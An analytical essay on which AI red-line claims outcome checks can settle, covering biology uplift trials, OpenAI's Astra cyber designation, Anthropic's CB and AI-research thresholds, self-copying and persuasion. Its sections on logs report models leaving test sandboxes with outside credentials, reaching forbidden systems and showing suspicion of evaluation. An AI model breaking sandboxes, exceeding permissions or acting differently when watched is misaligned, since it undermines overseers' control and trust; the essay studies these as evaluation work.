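The physical results differ greatly from those on written tests, where Zhang and colleagues found that models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16. The two studies used models of the same generation, so better models do not explain the gap. Low completion rates do not fully explain it either, since the trial's upper limit of 2.62 corresponds to multiplying the odds of success by only about 3. But the ratios measure different things. A written question may depend on a single decision, while one mistake in the laboratory can ruin several days of work.

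The choice of tasks probably explains part of the gap. Questions on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test include the relevant details in the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory has to notice those details, describe them to the model, and recognize a bad answer.

Another common explanation is tacit skill, know-how that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work was useful. But cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit skill, had by far the highest success rate of the core tasks and showed the clearest sign of a benefit from AI. Molecular cloning showed no such sign, and much of its difficulty lies in choosing the right pieces of DNA before any physical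 work begins.

The models' mistakes fit this pattern better. They often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the cloning task. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans analyzed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They concluded that lack of tacit skill was not the only barrier.

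Biosecurity researchers Jia, Bostock and Mak doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest form of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial. The low completion rates in Cambridge are some evidence against their view, at least for people with eight weeks and no teacher.

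Participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But participants who used the models more or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Poor use is still a possible explanation, because participants who were struggling may have asked for more help, and longer conversations are not necessarily more useful.

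Success was concentrated in a few participants. Four people in one group and five in the other completed all three core tasks, whereas the separate success rates imply only one or two per group if success on each task had been unrelated to success on the others. In cell culture, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had 1.9 times the odds of success, a difference about as large as that between the two groups. A red line may concern the ablest or most persistent novices, and an average over 77 people is a poor guide to how much a model could help them.

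Bad advice seems the best-supported reason that models did not help with cloning, and the trial had too few completions to confirm a modest overall benefit. If bad advice was the reason, the cloning result could become outdated sooner than if novices lacked manual skill, because a new model may well give better advice but its release won't improve their manual skill.

### What the harmless stand-in leaves out

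A person who completed all three core tasks had not produced a virus from scratch, because participants worked on the stages separately and Hong and colleagues simplified some of them, especially the cloning. Participants also had an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials. Someone planning an attack would have to obtain both, perhaps without attracting attention, and might fail before starting any biological work.

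The trial also did not test scaling up. Participants passed the virus task by submitting a small sample, which does not show that they could make a large quantity or keep it stable.

Skill with a harmless virus also may not carry over to a dangerous one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that adeno-associated virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. A novice who succeeded with the simpler virus might fail with a harder one, so a large gain in a trial like this would not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon. Testers could test this safely by having the same people work with several harmless agents of different difficulty and checking whether success with one predicts success with the others.

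Other conditions made the trial harder than real life. Participants could not ask another person for help or study the tasks outside the sessions, and they had at most 156 hours. A determined person could practice for a year or find an experienced partner. Novices outside the trial could therefore do better or worse than its completion rates.

### Newer models and experiments that models design

There appears to be no published randomized trial of novices working in a laboratory with 2026 models. The nearest evidence comes from internal studies by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But five people in Cambridge finished without a model, so this finding needs a comparison group before it can count as evidence of uplift.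 The institute also reported that models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus, compared with the internet alone, though this doesn't show that they could carry it out.

The advice seems to have improved. An illustration published with the transcript analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues shows a mid-2025 model recommending the wrong DNA pieces and the wrong method, and a 2026 model getting both right. If bad advice was the main obstacle in cloning, a new trial might show a larger benefit. It might also show that participants who received the right advice failed at the next step.

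Models can also do more than answer a novice's questions. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organization GovAI, describes early cases in which AI directs the design of experiments and people carry them out. The paper treats laboratories that a model could operate through robots as a future possibility, though it cites early demonstrations.

Physical results can test a model's designs even when experts do all the laboratory work. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute had AI models propose complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, then built and tested 285 of them. Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary* reports that 16 worked, or about 6%. A design counted as working if the bacteria produced new viruses that went on to infect other cells. The experiment shows that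 AI can design a working virus of this kind, but not that it can help a novice build one, because skilled researchers did the building.

### The price of a physical result

The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to a post by one of the trial's organizers (METR, 2026). That falls between the post's figures for two leading written tests, about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But testers can rerun a written test on each new model for very little money, while a new trial needs new participants. At the same average cost per person, a trial with 320 people in each group would cost almost $8 million, though the real figure would probably be lower because many costs do not rise with the number of participants.

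Time is a bigger problem than money. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Companies launched four leading models during the trial, and participants could use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only toward the end, so the result describes a mixture of models. Hong and colleagues published the result in February 2026, six months after the last session, and all the models involved now have successors.

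METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year and using written tests for the releases in between. Each trial would show how well high scores on those tests predict laboratory results. METR concedes that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is not possible once people have downloaded the model.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a similar combination. They would use a few large trials to find the exact points at which a model helps or misleads people, then recreate those points in text, images and video that testers can present to every new model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a partly similar test, with 100 tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data. It is still a computer test, and only another trial could show whether a model that does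 well on it helps a novice finish the work.

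## Which red-line claims an outcome check can settle

The Cambridge trial could settle a red line worded in percentage points and still leave open one worded as a ratio. Most published red lines are less precise than either, with words such as "significantly", "hardened" and "novel". An outcome check can confirm what happened in a test without showing whether those words apply.

### The parts of a red-line claim

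A red line on what a model can do usually has up to six parts: an actor, an action, a target, an amount of help, a severity and a set of conditions. This invented example has all six: "No model may enable a person without security training, working alone, to shut down a hospital's network for long enough to endanger patients."

| Part | In the example | What an outcome can confirm | What remains for judgment |
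|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person without security training | What the recruited participants achieved | Whether they resemble likely attackers |
| Action | Shutting down a network | Whether the network stopped | Little, if the rule defines a shutdown |
| Target | A hospital's network | Whether the attack worked on the testers' copy | Whether real hospitals have better protection |
| Amount of help | "Enable" | The difference between people with and without the model | How large a difference counts |
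| Severity | Long enough to endanger patients | How long the network was down | When a shutdown becomes dangerous |
| Conditions | Working alone | Whether anyone else helped | Whether real attackers would work alone |

The action is usually the easiest part of a red-line claim to check. How much the model helps is usually the hardest, because measuring it requires a comparison with people who don't have the model. That comparison isn't needed if a model carries out the whole attack after a plain request, as the agents in RAND's retest did with their challenges.

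*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators specify a similar list, plus the bottleneck the model removes and whether the same ability also helps defenders. A novice, an expert and a state start with different skills, money and materials, so the same model can pose very different risks depending on which of them uses it. A claim that a model is "dangerous" therefore can't be judged simply true or false if it leaves out who would use the model.

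International red lines often leave out most of these parts. In November 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the two presidents want people involved in major military decisions, but that neither side has explained how this will work. According to *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (Xinhua, 2026), participants at a summit in Barbados that month urged support for an initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments there to develop a framework within a year and called for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems. Evaluators would first need to know which actions, by whom, count as a loss of human control.

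### OpenAI's Critical threshold and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks using flaws that the software's maintainers don't yet know about) of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems", "without human intervention". The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a general goal.

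On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra had, making it the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

The most relevant evidence came from two tests on widely used products, a browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (additional instances of a model that work on parts of a task). Human experts supervised the runs for safety and confirmed the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the protections in the public release, and asked Astra to adapt the attack. It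 succeeded against the public release 12 hours later. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

These outcomes establish that the action occurred and that it worked on two real targets. They don't settle what "many" means, since the framework gives no number. Irregular also tested Astra on its FrontierCyber benchmark, where Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. Irregular reproduced one of these flaws in several versions of a widely used database system, including the latest at the time.

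The word "hardened" is a bigger problem. OpenAI calls the browser and operating system it tested hardened, but its system card also reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Both accounts can be accurate if the two organizations use the word for different levels of protection. OpenAI is withholding product names and configurations while maintainers repair the flaws, which is sensible but means outsiders can't judge how hard the targets were to attack.

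Even "without human intervention" needs some interpretation. People noticed that the first browser test had used the wrong version, and they set the new goal. OpenAI's plain-language summary uses a looser condition, "without a person guiding each step". The human involvement hardly weakens the finding, because the new instruction supplied no technical help and the attack on the public version worked.

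The evidence for the other way of reaching the threshold is weaker. Astra completed nine of Irregular's 10 long attack scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%, which was 32 percentage points above Sol's. These results support the "end-to-end" part of the threshold, but completing an attack doesn't show that its strategy was novel. Someone has to compare the strategy with earlier attacks and decide how different it needs to be.

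The designation seems well founded if successes on several kinds of current, widely used software count as "many hardened" systems. A reader who reserves "hardened" for Irregular's hardest targets could accept all the results and still reject the designation. The designation also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so OpenAI had less reason to exaggerate than a developer that declares its model safe, although a reputation for powerful models has commercial value.

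### CB-1 and the meaning of "significantly help"

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes a model with CB-1 capabilities as one that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. In a later summary, Anthropic describes a model that could "meaningfully help" such a person synthesize a known weapon. This summary leaves out deployment, although someone who can make a substance may be unable to deliver it.

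Because testers can only measure help with harmless work, they have to decide how much of it counts as significant.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose expressing the gain as a ratio, U, of people's performance with the model to their performance without it. They recommend planning a trial around the smallest ratio that would cause concern, and give five as an example. If "significantly help" meant a fivefold gain in completing the core tasks, the Cambridge trial would have shown that the mid-2025 models fell short under its conditions, since the upper limit of its interval was 2.62. If it meant a twofold gain, the trial would have left the claim open. The phrase doesn't specify a ratio, and laboratory data can't determine which one it should mean.

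Companies also word their commitments differently. OpenAI has used the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Anthropic has used "significantly help". Vaccaro and colleagues found that developers test such commitments with different tasks, criteria and reporting practices, so one company's finding of no significant help can't be compared with another's.

If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability and needs the highest level of scrutiny. But a small comparison group can fail by chance. If 1% of novices could succeed unaided, a group of 76 would contain no successes about 47% of the time (0.99⁷⁶). One success in the group using the model would then make U infinite, even if the model had contributed nothing. An infinite ratio is a good reason to run a larger trial, but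 it is weak evidence when it rests on one or two successes.

Anthropic avoids some of these difficulties by acting before the claim is settled. The notes on Mythos Preview describe the threshold as "likely crossed", partly because the model gives specific information that saves even experts substantial time, although the threshold concerns people with basic training. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. This decision about safeguards can be right even if a trial would have found no large gain.

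### CB-2 and the meaning of "novel"

For CB-2, Anthropic asks whether a model can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. This wording is recent, and an earlier version referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it narrows the threshold to replacing scarce experts and excludes other ways a model might help. His objection has some merit, because a model that made an existing team much faster without replacing anyone on it could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

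Novelty is hard to check. A new weapon design has no known answer to put in an answer key. Building the weapon would show whether the design works, but nobody should build one to find out. A working design may also not be new, and judging that requires someone who knows the field well enough to tell a real advance from a small variation.

The evidence in Anthropic's latest system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, is largely expert judgment. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the card's account of two exercises in which people used the model, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Graders scored the participants' reports, and no report so far has received more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said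 they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

Fifteen eight-hour days are 120 hours, or 7.5 times the 16 hours that the participants were asked about. That would be a large speedup, but in producing plans that the graders considered unlikely to work. The 15 days are an estimate, as are the participants' statements about what they could have done alone. A comparison group working without the model would have provided a measurement.

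Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work, so a model like it would be a poor judge of novelty, the quality that was missing. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the answer. Without such a number, a rise from 8.4 to 15 days, or even to 30, would not settle whether a model had reached CB-2.

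In an outside review of the same finding for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic depends on tests that require a lot of human labor. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR could identify was a sequence-design task from May 2026. Anthropic said it held its conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

OpenAI has tried to use outcomes in a similar assessment by asking models to predict unpublished laboratory measurements. One test uses 411 small changes to a well-studied human protein. The model is given the measured effects of about half of them and predicts the rest. Its score is the share of the variation in the measurements that its predictions explain. Astra scored 0.40, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60. In another test, the model predicts which mutations will appear as bacterial viruses and their surroundings evolve over 30 days. Lower scores are better on this test, and the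 best Astra version scored 12.58, missing the threshold of 9.40.

The answers to these tests come from instruments, and a model can't find them online. But the thresholds came from internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for the evolution test, and OpenAI says setting them is difficult. The company acknowledges that predicting the effects of changes to a known protein is a more constrained task than designing something new. It considers a low score possible evidence of limited ability, but a high score would be harder to interpret because designing something new may require skills the test doesn't cover.

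OpenAI retired an older test that treated another AI model's predictions as the correct answers. A tested model could have scored well by reproducing the other model's mistakes, and the test could not establish whether a higher score meant better biological results. The automatic scoring was repeatable, but nobody had confirmed the result in a laboratory.

### Copying itself

At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists agreed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Copying looks easy to check, since a second copy is either running or not.

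The word "copy" needs a definition first. Astra's 64 subagents were additional running instances, but nobody regarded them as crossing a red line, because they ran on OpenAI's systems with its permission. The worrying case is a model that obtains its own parameters and runs them on computers its developer doesn't control. Testing for this on the open internet could cause the event the red line forbids.

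Testers therefore break the process into component skills, such as obtaining computing resources, transferring a large file and starting a program on another machine. They test these skills in closed environments with harmless substitutes. A program can compare the transferred file with the original and confirm that the copy responds. Passing a test is good evidence of the skill it covers.

It takes more judgment to infer from separate passes that a model could complete the whole sequence. A simulated hosting company may accept a new customer that a real one would reject, and a model that passes every test separately may fail when each step depends on the last. A failure on one component is informative only if the model could not get around that step outside the test. Testers could reduce the uncertainty by running the whole sequence in one closed environment, but they would still have to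 argue that its obstacles match the real ones.

### The speed of AI research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that does AI research. A model crosses it by substituting for the company's research staff or by causing "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration", which the company tests against a doubling of the pace of progress. The acceleration is:

acceleration = time the progress would have taken without AI / time it took with AI

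A laboratory can observe how long its work took with AI, but not how long the same work would have taken without it. Suppose the work took six months. If the managers believe it would have taken 11 months without AI, they will calculate an acceleration of 1.8, which is below the red line. If they believe it would have taken 13 months, they will calculate 2.2, which is above the line, and the laboratory's records are consistent with either belief.

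Individual research tasks are much easier to check. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its internal experiments, which had taken researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%), below the company's threshold for the High level. Another test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI cautions that success on this test doesn't show that a model could design and operate the largest training runs.

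Speeding up a task also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If coding takes up half of a researcher's 40-hour week and AI makes it 10 times faster, the same work takes 22 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time, the overall pace would only double. Any further speedup depends on planning, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results, which are harder to time.

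Asking staff how much AI helps them doesn't solve the problem, because it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites METR's own research on this difficulty. Task-based tests are also becoming less useful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's next report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning strong models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

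According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated shortly before Mythos 5.2's system card appeared that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially by up to 3. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold of 2. Mowshowitz argues that the company could not be confident of this. The estimate concerned a different internal model, which weakens his argument, though he considers the two reasonably close in capability. Such an estimate doesn't establish that a model has crossed the threshold, but it is poor support for a claim that the model is safely below it.

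### Real donations and harmful persuasion

Researchers often test persuasion by asking people whether they changed their minds, but the answers may not predict what people do. Whether people donate money is a firmer outcome. Hackenburg and colleagues counted real donations in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) and found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising them.

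A payment record can confirm that someone gave money and how much. With random assignment, the difference between groups is also good evidence that the AI caused the extra donations. The study therefore settles the claim that AI can outperform professionals at getting people to act, which many people would have left to opinion.

But a donation is not in itself harmful, and a payment record doesn't show whether the donor was manipulated. The donor may have heard accurate reasons and remain glad to have given, or may have been lied to or pressured while lonely. To tell these cases apart, someone must read the conversations and decide which methods were improper. A program might help by checking factual statements, but a manipulative appeal can also use true ones.

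The step from donations to elections is also large. CSIS points out that AI can generate propaganda at scale, but political influence also requires an audience and access to platforms. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing how well a stand-in task predicts performance on similar tasks before applying its results to more distant ones. Their example of strong predictive performance is an R² above 0.25, which means the stand-in explains more than a quarter of the variation in the other results. A donation test could meet that standard and still leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained, so there would be considerable doubt about what it shows for political campaigns.

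### What logs show about conduct

Some red lines concern what a system does rather than what it can do. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from using any account its operator has not assigned to it. If the logs are complete and the permissions are written down, a program can compare the two and find every violation. This is manageable even for large incidents. According to CSIS, after the attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

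Developers can also count violations in tests. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and a model could solve most of them only by leaving the environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios and could easily be due to chance, but the drop from Mythos 5.1 is far too large to be due to chance.

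These counts measure behavior in a test. Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. OpenAI reports that in a different test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a note to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

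Logs also don't show why a system acted. An agent that opened a forbidden file may have misread its instructions, thought the file was part of the exercise, or put its score ahead of the rule, and the logs could be the same in all three cases. The reason matters for repairing the model and predicting what it will do next, but a red line doesn't have to depend on it. A rule such as "the agent must not use unassigned accounts" can be checked without knowing the agent's motive. If the rule were "the agent must not intend to exceed its authority," every violation would lead to a dispute about intent.

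Logs alone may not show whether the United States and China are keeping the agreement between Trump and Xi. A military system could record that an officer had approved each strike. If an officer approved 40 strikes in 20 minutes, or one every 30 seconds, the log would prove that a person was involved, and its timestamps would be grounds for suspicion, but it would not establish whether the officer had enough time and information to refuse. CSIS recommends independent tests of whether human judgment remains meaningful when AI speeds up military decisions. Those tests require a standard for "meaningful", which the two governments have yet to explain.

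### Banned uses

The European Union's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring. The ban covers systems that evaluate people over time based on their behavior or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavorable treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The ban applies regardless of how accurate the system's predictions are.

Suppose a program combines records of late payments into a score. A bank uses it to decide on loans, and a city uses it to decide whose children can attend a popular school. A capability test would give the same result for both uses, because the program is identical. An audit could confirm where the data came from and who lost a place because of the score. Someone would still have to judge whether school admission is unrelated to paying bills on time, and whether denying those children a place was justified.

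Mass surveillance raises the same difficulty. An agency might use a system that recognizes one person across many video feeds to find a missing child or to follow everyone who attended a protest. Search records can show how many people the agency tracked and for how long, but whether the tracking was lawful, necessary or excessive depends on its purpose and the country's rules. Testing the model before release can't settle these questions because the use has not yet happened.

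Even when a developer can see how its model is used, it may not know the user's purpose. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models "could support biological weapons development". The company can establish from its records what the scientists asked. The word "could" reflects uncertainty about why they asked, because research on a disease and preparation for a weapon may involve some of the same questions.

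### From outcomes to judgment

The table ranks these claims from those that outcomes mostly settle to those that judgment mostly settles.

| Red-line claim | What an outcome can confirm | What remains for judgment |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exceeded its written permissions | The action and the rule it broke | How serious the violation was, and why it happened |
| A model can exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems | A working attack on current software | What counts as "many" and "hardened" |
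| A model can copy itself without approval | Each component skill in a closed environment | Whether the skills would combine outside it |
| A model can manipulate people at scale | Donations and other recorded choices | Whether the influence was improper or would carry over to politics |
| A model significantly helps novices make known weapons (CB-1) | The gain on harmless laboratory work | How large a gain counts, and what the stand-in predicts |
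| AI has doubled the pace of AI research | The results and speed of individual tasks | How long the progress would have taken without AI |
| A model can replace rare experts in developing novel weapons (CB-2) | Predictions of unpublished measurements | Novelty, feasibility and the link to weapons |
| People control major military decisions | A record of approval | Whether the approval was meaningful |
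| Nobody uses AI for social scoring or mass surveillance | Who received a score or was tracked, and what followed | Purpose, context and proportionality |

The order of the rows is a judgment, and better wording can move a claim up. CB-1 would move up if Anthropic specified a ratio and a set of harmless tasks. The last two rows would move less, because a precise rule about approval times or numbers of people would still leave out much of what the red lines are meant to protect.

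### Does checking draw attention away from graver harms?

Critics can object that if developers prefer red lines they can test with outcome checks, they may leave out the gravest dangers because those are hard to measure. Testers can run hundreds of attacks on a browser and publish exact scores, while for a claim about novel weapons they run a few expert exercises and give an estimate in working days. Yet a novel pathogen could kill far more people than most browser attacks.

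Exact numbers can also reassure people more than they should. Vaccaro and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present general improvements in ability as progress on safety. A developer could similarly publish 20 precise cyber results and one vague paragraph on biology, and readers might take the precise results as a sign that the developer was careful throughout.

The objection is partly right, but ease of testing is not the only reason cyber has received attention. CSIS observes that AI training favors skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. Being easy to check therefore also helps an ability advance, and cyber red lines were among the first to need good tests. The same observation is a reason for concern about biology, where a developer that waits for a result as clear as a captured flag may wait too long, because the only such result would be a weapon.

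An outcome check can establish the facts, leaving experts to argue over what they mean. In the case of the Astra designation, OpenAI's account is that the model attacked the public version of a browser and that Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. People who accept this account can still disagree about what "hardened" means, but that is a much narrower question than whether Astra seems dangerous.

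Facts can also change an expert's verdict. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including results from its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It still considered the original report's evidence inadequate.

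This division of labor works less well toward the bottom of the table. For CB-2, the closest results that can be checked are predictions about proteins and about viruses that infect bacteria, so the experts must mostly use their own judgment to decide what those results imply about weapons. Many of those experts also work for the developer or were invited by it. They can make their judgment easier to challenge by writing down beforehand which results would change it and by publishing their disagreements along with their conclusion.

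A red line can also require action before anyone has settled the claim. When OpenAI could not rule out in August that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, more than three weeks before the designation. That approach suits grave harms that nobody can safely test. But experts can almost never rule out a vaguely worded danger, and a rule that always applies does not distinguish one model from another. The developer therefore has to specify what evidence would rule the danger out, which for novel weapons is nearly as hard as specifying what would confirm it.
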